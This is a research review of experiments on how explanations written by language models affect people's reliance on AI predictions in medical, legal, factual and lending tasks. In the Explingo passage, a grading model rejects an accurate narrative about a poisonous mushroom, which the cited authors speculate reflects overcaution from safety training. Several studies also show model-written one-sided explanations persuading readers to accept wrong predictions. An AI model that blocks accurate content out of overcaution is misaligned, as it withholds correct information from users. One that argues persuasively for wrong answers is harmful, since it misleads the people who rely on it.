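In the experiment in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* (Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues, 2026), people identified the breed of a dog in a photograph with help from an image classifier that was separate from the language model. They always saw a heat map made with Grad-CAM, a method that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier. In half of the conditions, they also saw a narrative written by GPT-4o.

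The narratives made people more confident, especially when the classifier was right, but not more accurate overall. People were also more likely to accept a wrong breed when a narrative accompanied it, possibly because a heat map only marks an area. If it highlights a dog's head, the viewer still has to decide which breed the head looks more like, whereas a narrative can supply that judgment.

This comparison comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of the prose, because everyone saw the heat map. It suggests that the problem does not depend on a model explaining its own answers.

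Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions and measured their acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. The researchers, rather than a real predictor, chose the answers, including which would be wrong. They asked ChatGPT-4o why each chosen answer was correct and presented the results as the work of a fictional language model. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both.

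| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When they saw no explanation, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer was often the one people would have guessed. For example, many people will agree that the platypus is the only mammal that does not bear live young, although echidnas also lay eggs.

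Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. Because half the answers were right, people did slightly better overall with an explanation, even though they accepted more errors. Palod and colleagues found almost the same pattern with one-sided arguments for answers to exam problems.

The links, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, even though people opened a link only about 28% of the time. Readers can use a link to check an answer, whereas an explanation gives them more reasons to believe it. People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million.

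### Law-school admission questions

The best result for language-model explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, each of which asked them to reason about an argument. ChatGPT-5 both answered the questions and explained its answers. The researchers chose six questions it answered correctly and four it got wrong.

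| Shown with the question | Agreement with right predictions | Recovery from wrong ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and ChatGPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. A general rise in acceptance cannot explain this, because it would have made students correct fewer wrong answers. They were the only group to beat ChatGPT-5's score of 60%, although they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

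One likely reason is that a reader can check an answer against the argument. In an invented question of the same style, the argument is that bus lanes prevent accidents because accidents fell after a city added them, and the task is to choose the fact that would most weaken it. If the model wrongly chooses "the buses now run on time" over "police began enforcing the speed limit in the same month", its explanation may sound good, but the reader can reject it using only what is on the page. This fits the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check a prediction when checking takes little effort. The students also had an incentive to check, since they earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

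The prompt may have been just as important. It called for a sentence or two from ChatGPT-5 on each of the four options and how it related to the argument, and the students saw the output unedited. The text therefore described the right option even when ChatGPT-5 chose a wrong one, unlike a narrative that only defends the prediction. In the bus-lane example, describing speed enforcement as another possible cause of the fall in accidents would nearly reveal the answer.

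A companion experiment supports both explanations. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. For those who saw text, Claude 3.7 Sonnet both made the predictions and wrote the text. These participants accepted 84.2% of right predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group with AI help. People who saw a specialised image model's probabilities recovered from 37.5%. The differences in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the puzzles varied between groups because the researchers needed six right and four wrong predictions from each model.

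The researchers suggest that words help with verbal arguments but are hard to match to a pattern of shapes. However, the prompts also differed. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain only the option it thought best. The results of the two experiments could therefore differ because of the task, the model or the one-sided text, and the design does not separate these causes.

In another experiment with these puzzles, 27 people answered first on their own, then after seeing a prediction, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map or text written by the model that had made the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the prediction and was about the same, 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed with the prediction (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation.

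The law-school result needs repeating with more people. Each group had 20 students, so recovery rates of 47.5% and 27.5% mean 38 and 22 corrected answers out of 80. No group answered the questions without help, so it is hard to know whether the students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were simply better at such questions. The paper also gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, probably by mistake. The researchers confirmed the advantage in accuracy with direct comparisons between groups but reported none for recovery.

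The comparison with expert explanations also does not show that ChatGPT-5 explains better than people do. The expert explanations came from the 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, who took explanations of right answers from a test-preparation guide and shortened them to at most two sentences. The guide had no explanations for wrong answers, so they wrote their own in the same style.

Loan officers would probably gain less than the students did. Even if a narrative discussed the case for approval as fully as the case for refusal, officers could not tell from the page which was right. They might do better at catching errors that are visible on the page, such as a misstatement of the applicant's savings.

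### Ratings of understanding and trust

Some studies ask people how they feel about a prediction instead of having them act on it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained the outputs of various models, including a credit model and one that looked for defects in circuit boards. Each person saw seven charts twice, once alone and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not made any of the predictions.

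The explanations raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Both gains were highly significant, and an earlier run with GPT-4o and 63 other people produced similar ones. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most, which is encouraging because most loan applicants have never seen a SHAP chart.

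Neither gain shows that people would make better decisions. Participants rated their own understanding, and the study did not test whether those ratings were accurate. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, the more accurate practitioners tended to be less confident. Higher trust is an improvement only when the prediction is right. Truss and colleagues did not compare trust in right and wrong predictions or ask participants to accept or reject any. They acknowledge that the explanations could have created an illusion of understanding, and recommend that later studies measure comprehension, error detection and reliance.

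Some explanations contained arguments for trusting the system that were not in the chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted to end with how the chart helps real users and to include any known gains in accuracy, so its explanation of the circuit-board chart reported that heat maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Understanding rose more for this chart than for any other. A reader could reasonably have trusted the prediction more because of the reported improvement in detection, without understanding the chart any better.

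Another reason for caution is that people spent only about 5% longer on pages with an explanation, even though each explanation had six parts. The difference was not statistically significant. People may have skimmed the text, or read it instead of studying the chart.

High trust ratings and overreliance don't always go together. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people with the GPT-4 assistant were the least likely to stick to a right answer, but they tended to report less trust than people with the dashboard or the scripted chatbots. A bank that used a trust questionnaire to monitor its staff could therefore miss the group that deferred most.

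In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) separated right answers from wrong ones. They asked 205 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted 40 answers to test questions, of which 30 were wrong. The researchers assigned the answers themselves instead of using a predictive model, and had Llama 3.3 70B write persuasive explanations for them. After each rating, people chose what they had based it on, and in about 65% of cases they chose the explanation.

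Those ratings were almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for right ones (4.59). Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on a persuasive explanation cannot detect a wrong answer. The comparison exaggerates the problem because it leaves out many of the people who did detect one. They are likely to say that they relied on their own knowledge, which excludes their low ratings. Ratings based on prior knowledge averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

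Without this selection, people were often better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On easy questions, they rated wrong answers 3.69 and right ones 4.98. They also trusted wrong answers about a point less than right ones in mathematics and logic, in law and social science, and in politics and history. The results in the first two areas fit the idea that people resist a bad explanation when they can check its reasoning, but questions about history depend more on what a person already knows.

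On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They did the same in business (5.07 for wrong answers, 4.56 for right ones) and in biology, medicine and health (5.10 and 4.76), perhaps because they knew too little to check the explanation.

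## Expertise and reliance in medical diagnosis

If people trust wrong medical answers because they know too little to check them, doctors should be harder to mislead than patients. Researchers have tested this with skin photographs and scans, with conflicting results. In one experiment, a written explanation helped doctors reach the right diagnosis, but in another it made them more likely to accept a wrong one.

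### Chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to check a model's findings on chest X-rays. They wanted people who had learned to read such images but had not specialised in radiology. Each participant judged 80 images, and the model was wrong about 30% of them. For a quarter of the images, participants saw only the model's finding, such as pneumonia. For the rest, they also saw a heat map, a written explanation, or both.

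The text came from a generator trained on radiologists' reports, not from a large language model. The generator took the predicted finding as input, so its text supported that finding even when the finding was wrong.

Accuracy across all the images was about the same in every condition. But when the model was wrong, people with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than people with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. The most misleading texts were relatively correct ones, which can describe a shadow on the lung accurately but misidentify it. When a wrong finding came with a relatively correct text, people agreed with the finding 10.1 points more often than when they saw no explanation.

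Heat maps seem to have made up for some of this. Kayser and colleagues looked separately at cases where correct predictions had better explanations and wrong predictions had worse ones. In these cases, people with both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than people with neither. Text alone brought no such benefit. Participants still liked the text best and guessed that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the same classifier made both sets of predictions.

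### An experiment with lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with and without medical training in a much larger study. *Nature Medicine* published it under a new title on 4 August 2026. The detailed figures here are from the preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published article by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same two main results in round numbers.

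An image classifier made the diagnoses. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, explained each diagnosis from the photograph and the classifier's label. It had no attributions, so it had to generate its own reasons for the label.

The 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The classifier labeled ten correctly and two incorrectly. Everyone saw its label. In the simplest condition, the only other information was its confidence. Other participants saw a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar photographs with the same label, or GPT-4V's text.

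The researchers also varied when people saw the prediction. Some people judged each photograph before seeing the prediction, and could then change their answer. Others saw the prediction from the start and reconsidered their answer after the prediction disappeared.

### Lay people

With the classifier's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from mistaking fewer ordinary moles for melanoma. They did not become significantly better at recognising melanoma.

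The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the prediction. The figures seem to come only from those who had first answered alone.

| Shown with the label | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

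Text produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Compared with the prediction alone, neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was significant, but the swing between them was (p = 0.032). Text did not differ significantly from similar photographs on either kind of image. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that lay people follow a prediction more when text accompanies it, but not that text is worse than every other kind of explanation.

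Text explanations helped overall because the classifier was right five times out of six. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points to the gain when the classifier was right and 6.5 points to the loss when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, people would do better with the prediction alone once the classifier's accuracy fell below about 58%.

In Zewe's MIT News article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, one of the researchers observes that wrong predictions hurt people more than right ones help them. This could be true even if people follow wrong predictions no more readily than right ones, because someone who starts with 70% of answers right can gain only 30 points from good advice but lose 70 from bad advice. If people had started at 70% on both kinds of photograph, those with text would on balance have corrected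 45% of their mistakes and abandoned 30% of their right answers. They probably started lower on the photographs that fooled the classifier, and so abandoned a larger share of their right answers.

Poor text explanations also persuaded people. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness, with only moderate agreement. When the classifier was right, low-rated texts improved lay people's answers by about 9 points more than low-rated sets of similar photographs did, and about 11 points more than low-rated heat maps. Zewe reports that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, but the preprint's figures support only the weaker claim that poor texts could still persuade people.

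### Fitting a mole to the criteria for melanoma

One of the misleading photographs showed a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole that looks irregular. The classifier labelled it melanoma. GPT-4V then generated an explanation that the mole's symmetry, colour and border matched the signs of melanoma. For example, it wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

That statement may well have been true of this mole. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented a sign and more often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. A dermatologist knows how much asymmetry an ordinary mole can have, but a lay person who looks back at the photograph will find the asymmetry and take it as confirmation.

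The prompt made one-sided text likely. The researchers told GPT-4V to explain the diagnosis using the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that includes asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. They also told it to skip any criterion without visual evidence, list only those it was certain of and add nothing else. If a mole met three of the five criteria, the text would mention those three but not that the other two were missing. The participants had just learned the same checklist in a tutorial, so the text gave them a familiar argument without the contrary evidence. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

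### Physicians

The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases, mostly of four conditions that included Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis, and typed their three most likely diagnoses. The classifier was right about 79% of the time only because the researchers had selected the images. On the full test data, its average accuracy for the four conditions was 48%.

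Without help, physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and included it among their three diagnoses in 16.1%. The prediction greatly improved both figures, and the table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Shown with the label | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis among three |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 |
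| GPT-4V's text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Text explanations helped physicians least, although they helped lay people most. However, the 8.1-point gap between text explanations and the prediction alone in physicians' first diagnoses was not statistically significant. Zewe reports that physicians did best with only a prediction, which is true of their first diagnoses but not when all three diagnoses are counted.

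The most widely reported finding is that wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a "firewall". But the physicians started with only about one right answer in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. If a physician first diagnosed a case of Lyme disease as psoriasis, then switched to the classifier's equally wrong "atopic dermatitis", that would plainly be overreliance, but accuracy would not change. A better measure would be how often physicians adopted the classifier's wrong diagnosis, which the preprint does not report.

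When the classifier was right, the physicians given text gained 10 points less than those given only the prediction, and when it was wrong, they did only about 3 points better. Neither difference was significant, but if the pattern is real, it looks more like general distrust than an ability to spot errors.

One apparent benefit of text was that physicians who read it were more confident when they were more accurate (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without help). The reported p-value implies that the 0.49 correlation is based on only about 26 physicians.

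### Medical students and the measure of deference

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so comparing them directly cannot isolate the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the classifier more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

The researchers called participants "deferential" if they never gave a right answer when the classifier was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037) and 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

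This measure can count lack of skill as deference. Each physician saw two or three cases that the classifier got wrong. A physician who ignored the classifier and was right 11.5% of the time would get all of those cases wrong about three-quarters of the time, and so would count as deferential. Students with less knowledge would do so even more often. The same flaw weakens the finding that deferential people had done worse before they saw the prediction. The measure is better for lay people, because someone who ignored the classifier and was right 70% of the time would misjudge both cases that the classifier got wrong only 9% of the time.

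Resistance to wrong predictions also does not clearly grow with years in practice. In the preprint, people with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with one to three, but people with more than 20 years did not differ significantly from the least experienced. Columbia DBMI nevertheless states that resistance "scaled directly" with clinical experience.

### Seeing the prediction first

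Committing to an answer before seeing a prediction might protect people from overreliance, because they can then compare the prediction with their own judgment. Xu and colleagues recommend this order, and Columbia DBMI describes seeing the prediction first as the weak point in physicians' resistance.

The evidence in the preprint is weak. By the end of the second round, whether participants saw the prediction first or second made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Lay people who saw the prediction first performed about the same once it was hidden, so a second look without it did not undo its effect.

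The claim rests instead on the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, this share was 7 to 10 points higher when the prediction came first, depending on the type of explanation, but none of these differences was significant. Among physicians who read GPT-4V's text, it was 19 points higher, or 12 points after adjustment for other characteristics (p = 0.15). Physicians who saw only the label and its confidence showed no difference. These results justify repeating the experiment with more physicians, but they don't establish that text is especially dangerous when it comes first.

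Deciding before seeing advice is also not enough to prevent overreliance. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people with the GPT-4 assistant decided first, yet they gave up most of their right answers when the prediction was wrong. Waiting can also make advice less useful. Earlier research on diagnostic software found that suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they came early but had little effect once a physician had formed a hypothesis. Both findings could be true, because if early advice has more influence, it will help more when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong.

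### Radiologists and a model's own diagnosis

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues discuss that research on timing in their 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis for each case. A control group worked without help, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, which had diagnosed the patients itself.

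The advice came in one of three formats. The short format gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list gave five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, with a brief comment on each. The step-by-step format gave one diagnosis and went through the findings that supported it.

| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Radiologists followed right diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses | Accuracy compared with no help |
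|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| Step by step | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

For the list, the first three columns concern the top-ranked diagnosis. The ranges cover advice with correct explanations and advice with incorrect ones.

Only the step-by-step format led to significantly better results than no help. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The table supports this only when the step-by-step format is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step format as with the short one, so the long explanation did not help them reject errors. It also did not make them accept more errors, unlike in the results for lay people.

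Part of the benefit came from better diagnoses, because asking for a different explanation could change the diagnosis. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye socket and tumours in her liver. The step-by-step answer correctly identified a melanoma of the eye that had spread, while the list put metastatic carcinoma first and omitted melanoma.

The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step format still did best. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the list did best. Accuracy was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with the step-by-step format, 89.6% with the short format and 77.6% without help. The researchers point out that this restriction drops the cases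 where GPT-4's help mattered most. Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so neither check is decisive.

The list's failure is surprising, because students in the law-school experiment by Cohen and colleagues did well with a text that discussed every option. But one of those options had to be right, whereas GPT-4's list left out the right diagnosis in four of the 20 cases. Its comments also supported the ranking by describing the first diagnosis as the best fit and the last as the least likely. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth.

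### Expertise, task, format and predictor

Expertise probably helps, but it does not reliably prevent overreliance. The radiologists had practised medicine for almost 14 years on average, yet with the list they followed most of GPT-4's wrong first choices. Some would have reached the same wrong diagnosis alone, so these rates overstate GPT-4's influence, but that cannot easily explain why the rates were so much lower with the other formats. The doctors and students who read chest X-rays also had relevant training, and text explanations alone still misled them. Specialists also differ in how they respond to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with a plain prediction to 82.7%, but 20 of them did worse.

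The task was so difficult that the physicians started with few correct answers they could abandon, which explains much of the contrast between them and lay people. The radiology study avoids this problem by counting how often people gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4, and by that measure experts were clearly susceptible to overreliance too.

The format of an explanation also matters, although more length or detail is not always better or worse. The step-by-step answers tied GPT-4's diagnosis to facts in the patient's history, which radiologists could compare with the case. GPT-4V's bullet points about moles also referred to visible evidence, but lay people had no standard for judging it.

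For anyone who wants to use a separate narrator, the most important difference may be which system made the prediction. GPT-4 made its own diagnosis and could reach a better one when asked to explain its steps. GPT-4V was explaining a classifier's label that it could not change, and its prompt did not allow it to object. A bank's narrator is in the same position.

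## Checking narratives and prompting readers to doubt them

Some remedies try to make the narrative describe the prediction accurately, even if the language model writing it cannot reject the prediction. They compare the narrative with the attributions and correct or discard it when the two don't match. Other remedies give readers a reason to doubt the prediction, such as an argument against it or a warning. Researchers have tested some of these on people, but others are only proposals.

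### Returning errors to the narrator

He and Martens built a loop in which language models correct a narrative before anyone reads it. One model, the narrator, writes a draft from the SHAP table. A second model, the evaluator, extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the draft, and a simple program lists any mismatches with the table, such as an error in the value of "savings". The narrator receives this list with its draft and the original prompt, and revises the text. The loop ends when the program finds no mismatch or after two revisions.

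The researchers started from 100 drafts by an older DeepSeek model, choosing the worst of four batches so there would be plenty to correct. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both narrator and evaluator. Each narrative covered four features, so the error counts in the first three rows are out of 400.

| | First draft | One revision | Two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ranks | 38 | 12 | 4 |
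| Wrong signs | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong values | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Narratives with any error (of 100) | 30 | 6 | 3 |

The list of mismatches does not include the right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could usually find them in the table, but other models needed more help. When another component specified what to change, the number of narratives that still had errors fell from 14 to 5 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and from 21 to 8 for Mistral Medium 3.1.

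More detailed instructions could also prevent a correction. One draft discussed the four features in the right order but introduced the least important with "most critically", so the evaluator ranked that feature second. The narrator was told to reorder the sentences, which were already in order, and to change nothing else. It left the draft unchanged, including the misleading phrase.

Extra rounds of revision brought little improvement. After nine revisions, the five models' evaluators still reported errors in a total of 27 narratives, but the researchers attributed 23 of these reports to the evaluator misreading an acceptable text. Having five models extract the information and vote reduced Claude's faulty narratives from three to one, but it did not help DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was better at extraction than the models that outvoted it.

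The loop probably removes most errors of sign and rank, but the final error counts may be slightly too low, because He and Martens read only the narratives that the evaluator reported as faulty and not the many more that it passed. Since their scoring does not penalise vagueness, a narrator could also remove a value error by writing "some savings" instead of a number. The evaluator extracts the reason given for each feature's effect, but the program has nothing to compare it with, so a narrator can correct a sign and invent a new reason for it in the same revision.

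Adding a reviewer for coherence undid most of the improvement. In one version with Claude, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 20 after one revision, then rose to 28. The reviewer often suggested grouping the favourable factors, which makes a text easier to follow but may mean that the factors no longer appear in order of importance.

### Grading narratives before readers see them

A bank could also reject a bad narrative instead of repairing it. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two GPT-4o components, a Narrator and a Grader. The Narrator writes a narrative from the SHAP values, a sentence about what the predictor does, and a few sample narratives in the style the user wants. The Grader scores the narrative for accuracy, completeness, resemblance to the samples, and length. If the score is too low, the system can show the reader an ordinary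 chart instead.

Each of the four qualities contributes up to 4 points, so an inaccurate narrative could score as much as 12 out of 16 for being complete, short and in the right style. Narratives written without samples averaged only about 11.3, even though the Grader found all those from two of the three prompts accurate. A bank that set its threshold on the total score could therefore reject accurate narratives and accept inaccurate ones. Users can change the weights, but making accuracy a separate requirement would be safer.

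Zytek and colleagues tested the Grader's accuracy scores on 50 narratives that people had labelled. Its scores matched the labels on 48. The Grader wrongly passed one of the 16 inaccurate narratives and wrongly failed one of the 34 accurate ones. The researchers had adjusted its prompt until it did well on these 50 narratives, so this result probably overstates how well it would do on new ones.

The Grader did much worse on some of the narratives the system later produced. In one set, about PDF files that might contain malware, it failed every narrative from the two best-scoring configurations for accuracy. The sample narratives used words such as "larger", which the Grader could not check because it had no information about typical file sizes.

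In another set, the Grader marked a narrative inaccurate even though it correctly reported that the lack of odour and the broad gills had made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training had made GPT-4o cautious about a dangerous subject. GPT-4o may instead have graded the narrative against the assumption that an odourless mushroom is harmless. If so, this safeguard would tend to hide narratives that report something surprising, which are the ones most worth investigating.

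The researchers also suggest that future narratives could rationalize surprising patterns. In their example, a house's age raised its predicted price, and a narrator could explain this by the better building materials of the time. They think such reasons could help people discover new knowledge. But if the pattern came from an error in the data, the same explanation would make the error harder to notice.

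### An accurate narrative about a worthless prediction

Suppose a bank combines two databases incorrectly and attaches each past applicant's details to another customer's repayment record. A predictor trained on this data can learn only chance patterns. It will still return a probability for every new applicant, and SHAP will still divide that probability among the features.

In this invented case, the base value is 0.30 and the attributions are +0.08 for a 48-month term, +0.06 for having no checking account and −0.03 for savings of €400. They add up to a predicted risk of 0.41. The narrator writes:

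> The model estimated a 41% risk that you will not repay the loan. The 48-month term raised that estimate the most. Not having a checking account with the bank also raised it. Your savings of €400 lowered it slightly.

Every value, sign and rank in the text is correct, so the Grader would have no reason to reject it and the loop would end without a revision. Yet the prediction has nothing to do with whether this applicant will repay. The fault lies in the worthless predictor, which the attributions describe correctly.

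The bank could discover the problem by comparing past predictions with what borrowers later did, but not by comparing the narrative with the table. A label such as "checked for accuracy" would be true of the narrative but would mislead anyone who thought it referred to the prediction.

### Arguments for and against a prediction

Checking the text cannot catch a bad prediction, so readers have to catch it themselves. One way to help them is to present the case against the prediction as well as for it. The main evidence for this is an experiment by Palod and colleagues in which high-school graduates judged answers to difficult exam problems.

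Some groups saw arguments or only an answer. Another group saw DeepSeek R1's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before answering, and another saw a summary of the trace. Only the trace was R1's own account of its answer, because another model wrote the arguments afterwards. Neither set-up is the same as a narrator explaining a credit model.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
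|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 12 points |
| Arguments for | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but in their figures reasoning traces produced the same difference between right and wrong answers and the same accuracy of 60.4%. The two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, although that drop could easily be due to chance.

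The paper's measure of "false trust" is also a poor guide to overreliance. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, so it can fall even when people accept more wrong answers, if they also accept enough additional right ones. It was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation, compared with 43.9% when they saw arguments in favour.

The quality of the counterarguments may matter more than their presence. In one of the researchers' examples, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The case against the answer lists mistakes that someone could make, such as getting the sign of an intermediate result wrong, but does not identify any in the solution. Objections like these fit almost any answer, so they may lower people's confidence without helping them judge whether the answer is right.

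For problems that people said they already knew how to solve, accuracy was 62% with the two-sided explanation and 80% with the answer alone. This result probably rests on few judgments, but generic objections could well make people who are right doubt themselves. For problems that people thought they could solve with more time, the two-sided explanation did better, at 64% compared with 47%.

A loan narrative could include more specific counterarguments, because a SHAP table usually contains attributions for and against the prediction. However, the prediction already reflects both, so reporting that the missing account counted in an applicant's favour makes the narrative more balanced but isn't evidence that the refusal was wrong.

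### A second model that disagrees

A different model can provide a more independent objection. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested this on 178 people who had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. Everyone saw a model's prediction for 20 reviews. Some also saw highlighted words that supported the prediction. Others saw those words along with a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it. Another group saw evidence for both sides from the first model alone.

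The first model was wrong about eight of the 20 reviews. People who saw the second model's dissent accepted significantly fewer of these wrong predictions than people who saw one supporting explanation (p < 0.001). They also accepted fewer than people who saw both sides from a single model (p = 0.009), so the benefit did not come simply from having more to read. But a few participants said they chose whichever model had more words highlighted.

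Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. A person who rejects one more wrong prediction but gets the same total right must also have rejected one more right prediction. So unless accuracy rose by an amount too small for the study to detect, dissent made people reject more right predictions as well as more wrong ones. Reingold and colleagues instead take the similar accuracy as a sign that dissent reduced overreliance without making people reject good predictions.

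Dissent could not do better because the researchers used only reviews on which the models disagreed, so people saw an objection to every prediction. In the full test data, the models disagreed on only 10% of reviews. A bank that showed dissent only when its models disagreed would direct its staff to the cases that most need a second look.

Many errors would still pass without an objection, because similar models make similar mistakes. When Reingold and colleagues trained other models to disagree with the first, the new models corrected at most about 40% of its errors on the hotel reviews. The researchers can also retrain a model to give the opposite prediction for almost any chosen case. That would supply an objection for every loan application, but objections would then no longer help identify which applications to check.

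### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think about a case for themselves. For example, an officer may have to decide on an application before seeing the prediction. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with simply showing people explanations.

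People gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. These designs mostly benefited people with a high "need for cognition", who tend to enjoy mental effort. An officer who dislikes that effort may therefore be the most likely to accept a prediction without examining it, but would gain less from these designs. In the loan experiment by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, deciding first also did little to prevent overreliance on the GPT-4 assistant.

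### Explaining why a model is uncertain

Systems often report their confidence as a percentage, which does not explain the source of the uncertainty. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) presents a method for finding passages that agree or conflict with one another and affect the model's certainty, then having the model describe their effect in words.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested these explanations on 208 people. Each person saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty and two documents they could open. Half the verdicts were wrong. People could use the verdict or do more research.

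| Shown with the verdict and certainty | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

People who read about the model's uncertainty used the fewest wrong verdicts, but they also used the fewest right ones. These differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Explaining uncertainty may make people slightly more cautious in general, but the experiment gives little evidence that it helps them judge which verdicts to doubt.

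The effect on reading is clearer, as both kinds of explanation made people significantly less likely to open all the documents. Even an explanation of why the model was unsure seems to have replaced some of the reading that could have settled the question. Participants in every group still used far fewer wrong verdicts than right ones, which Warren and colleagues attribute to easy access to the documents.

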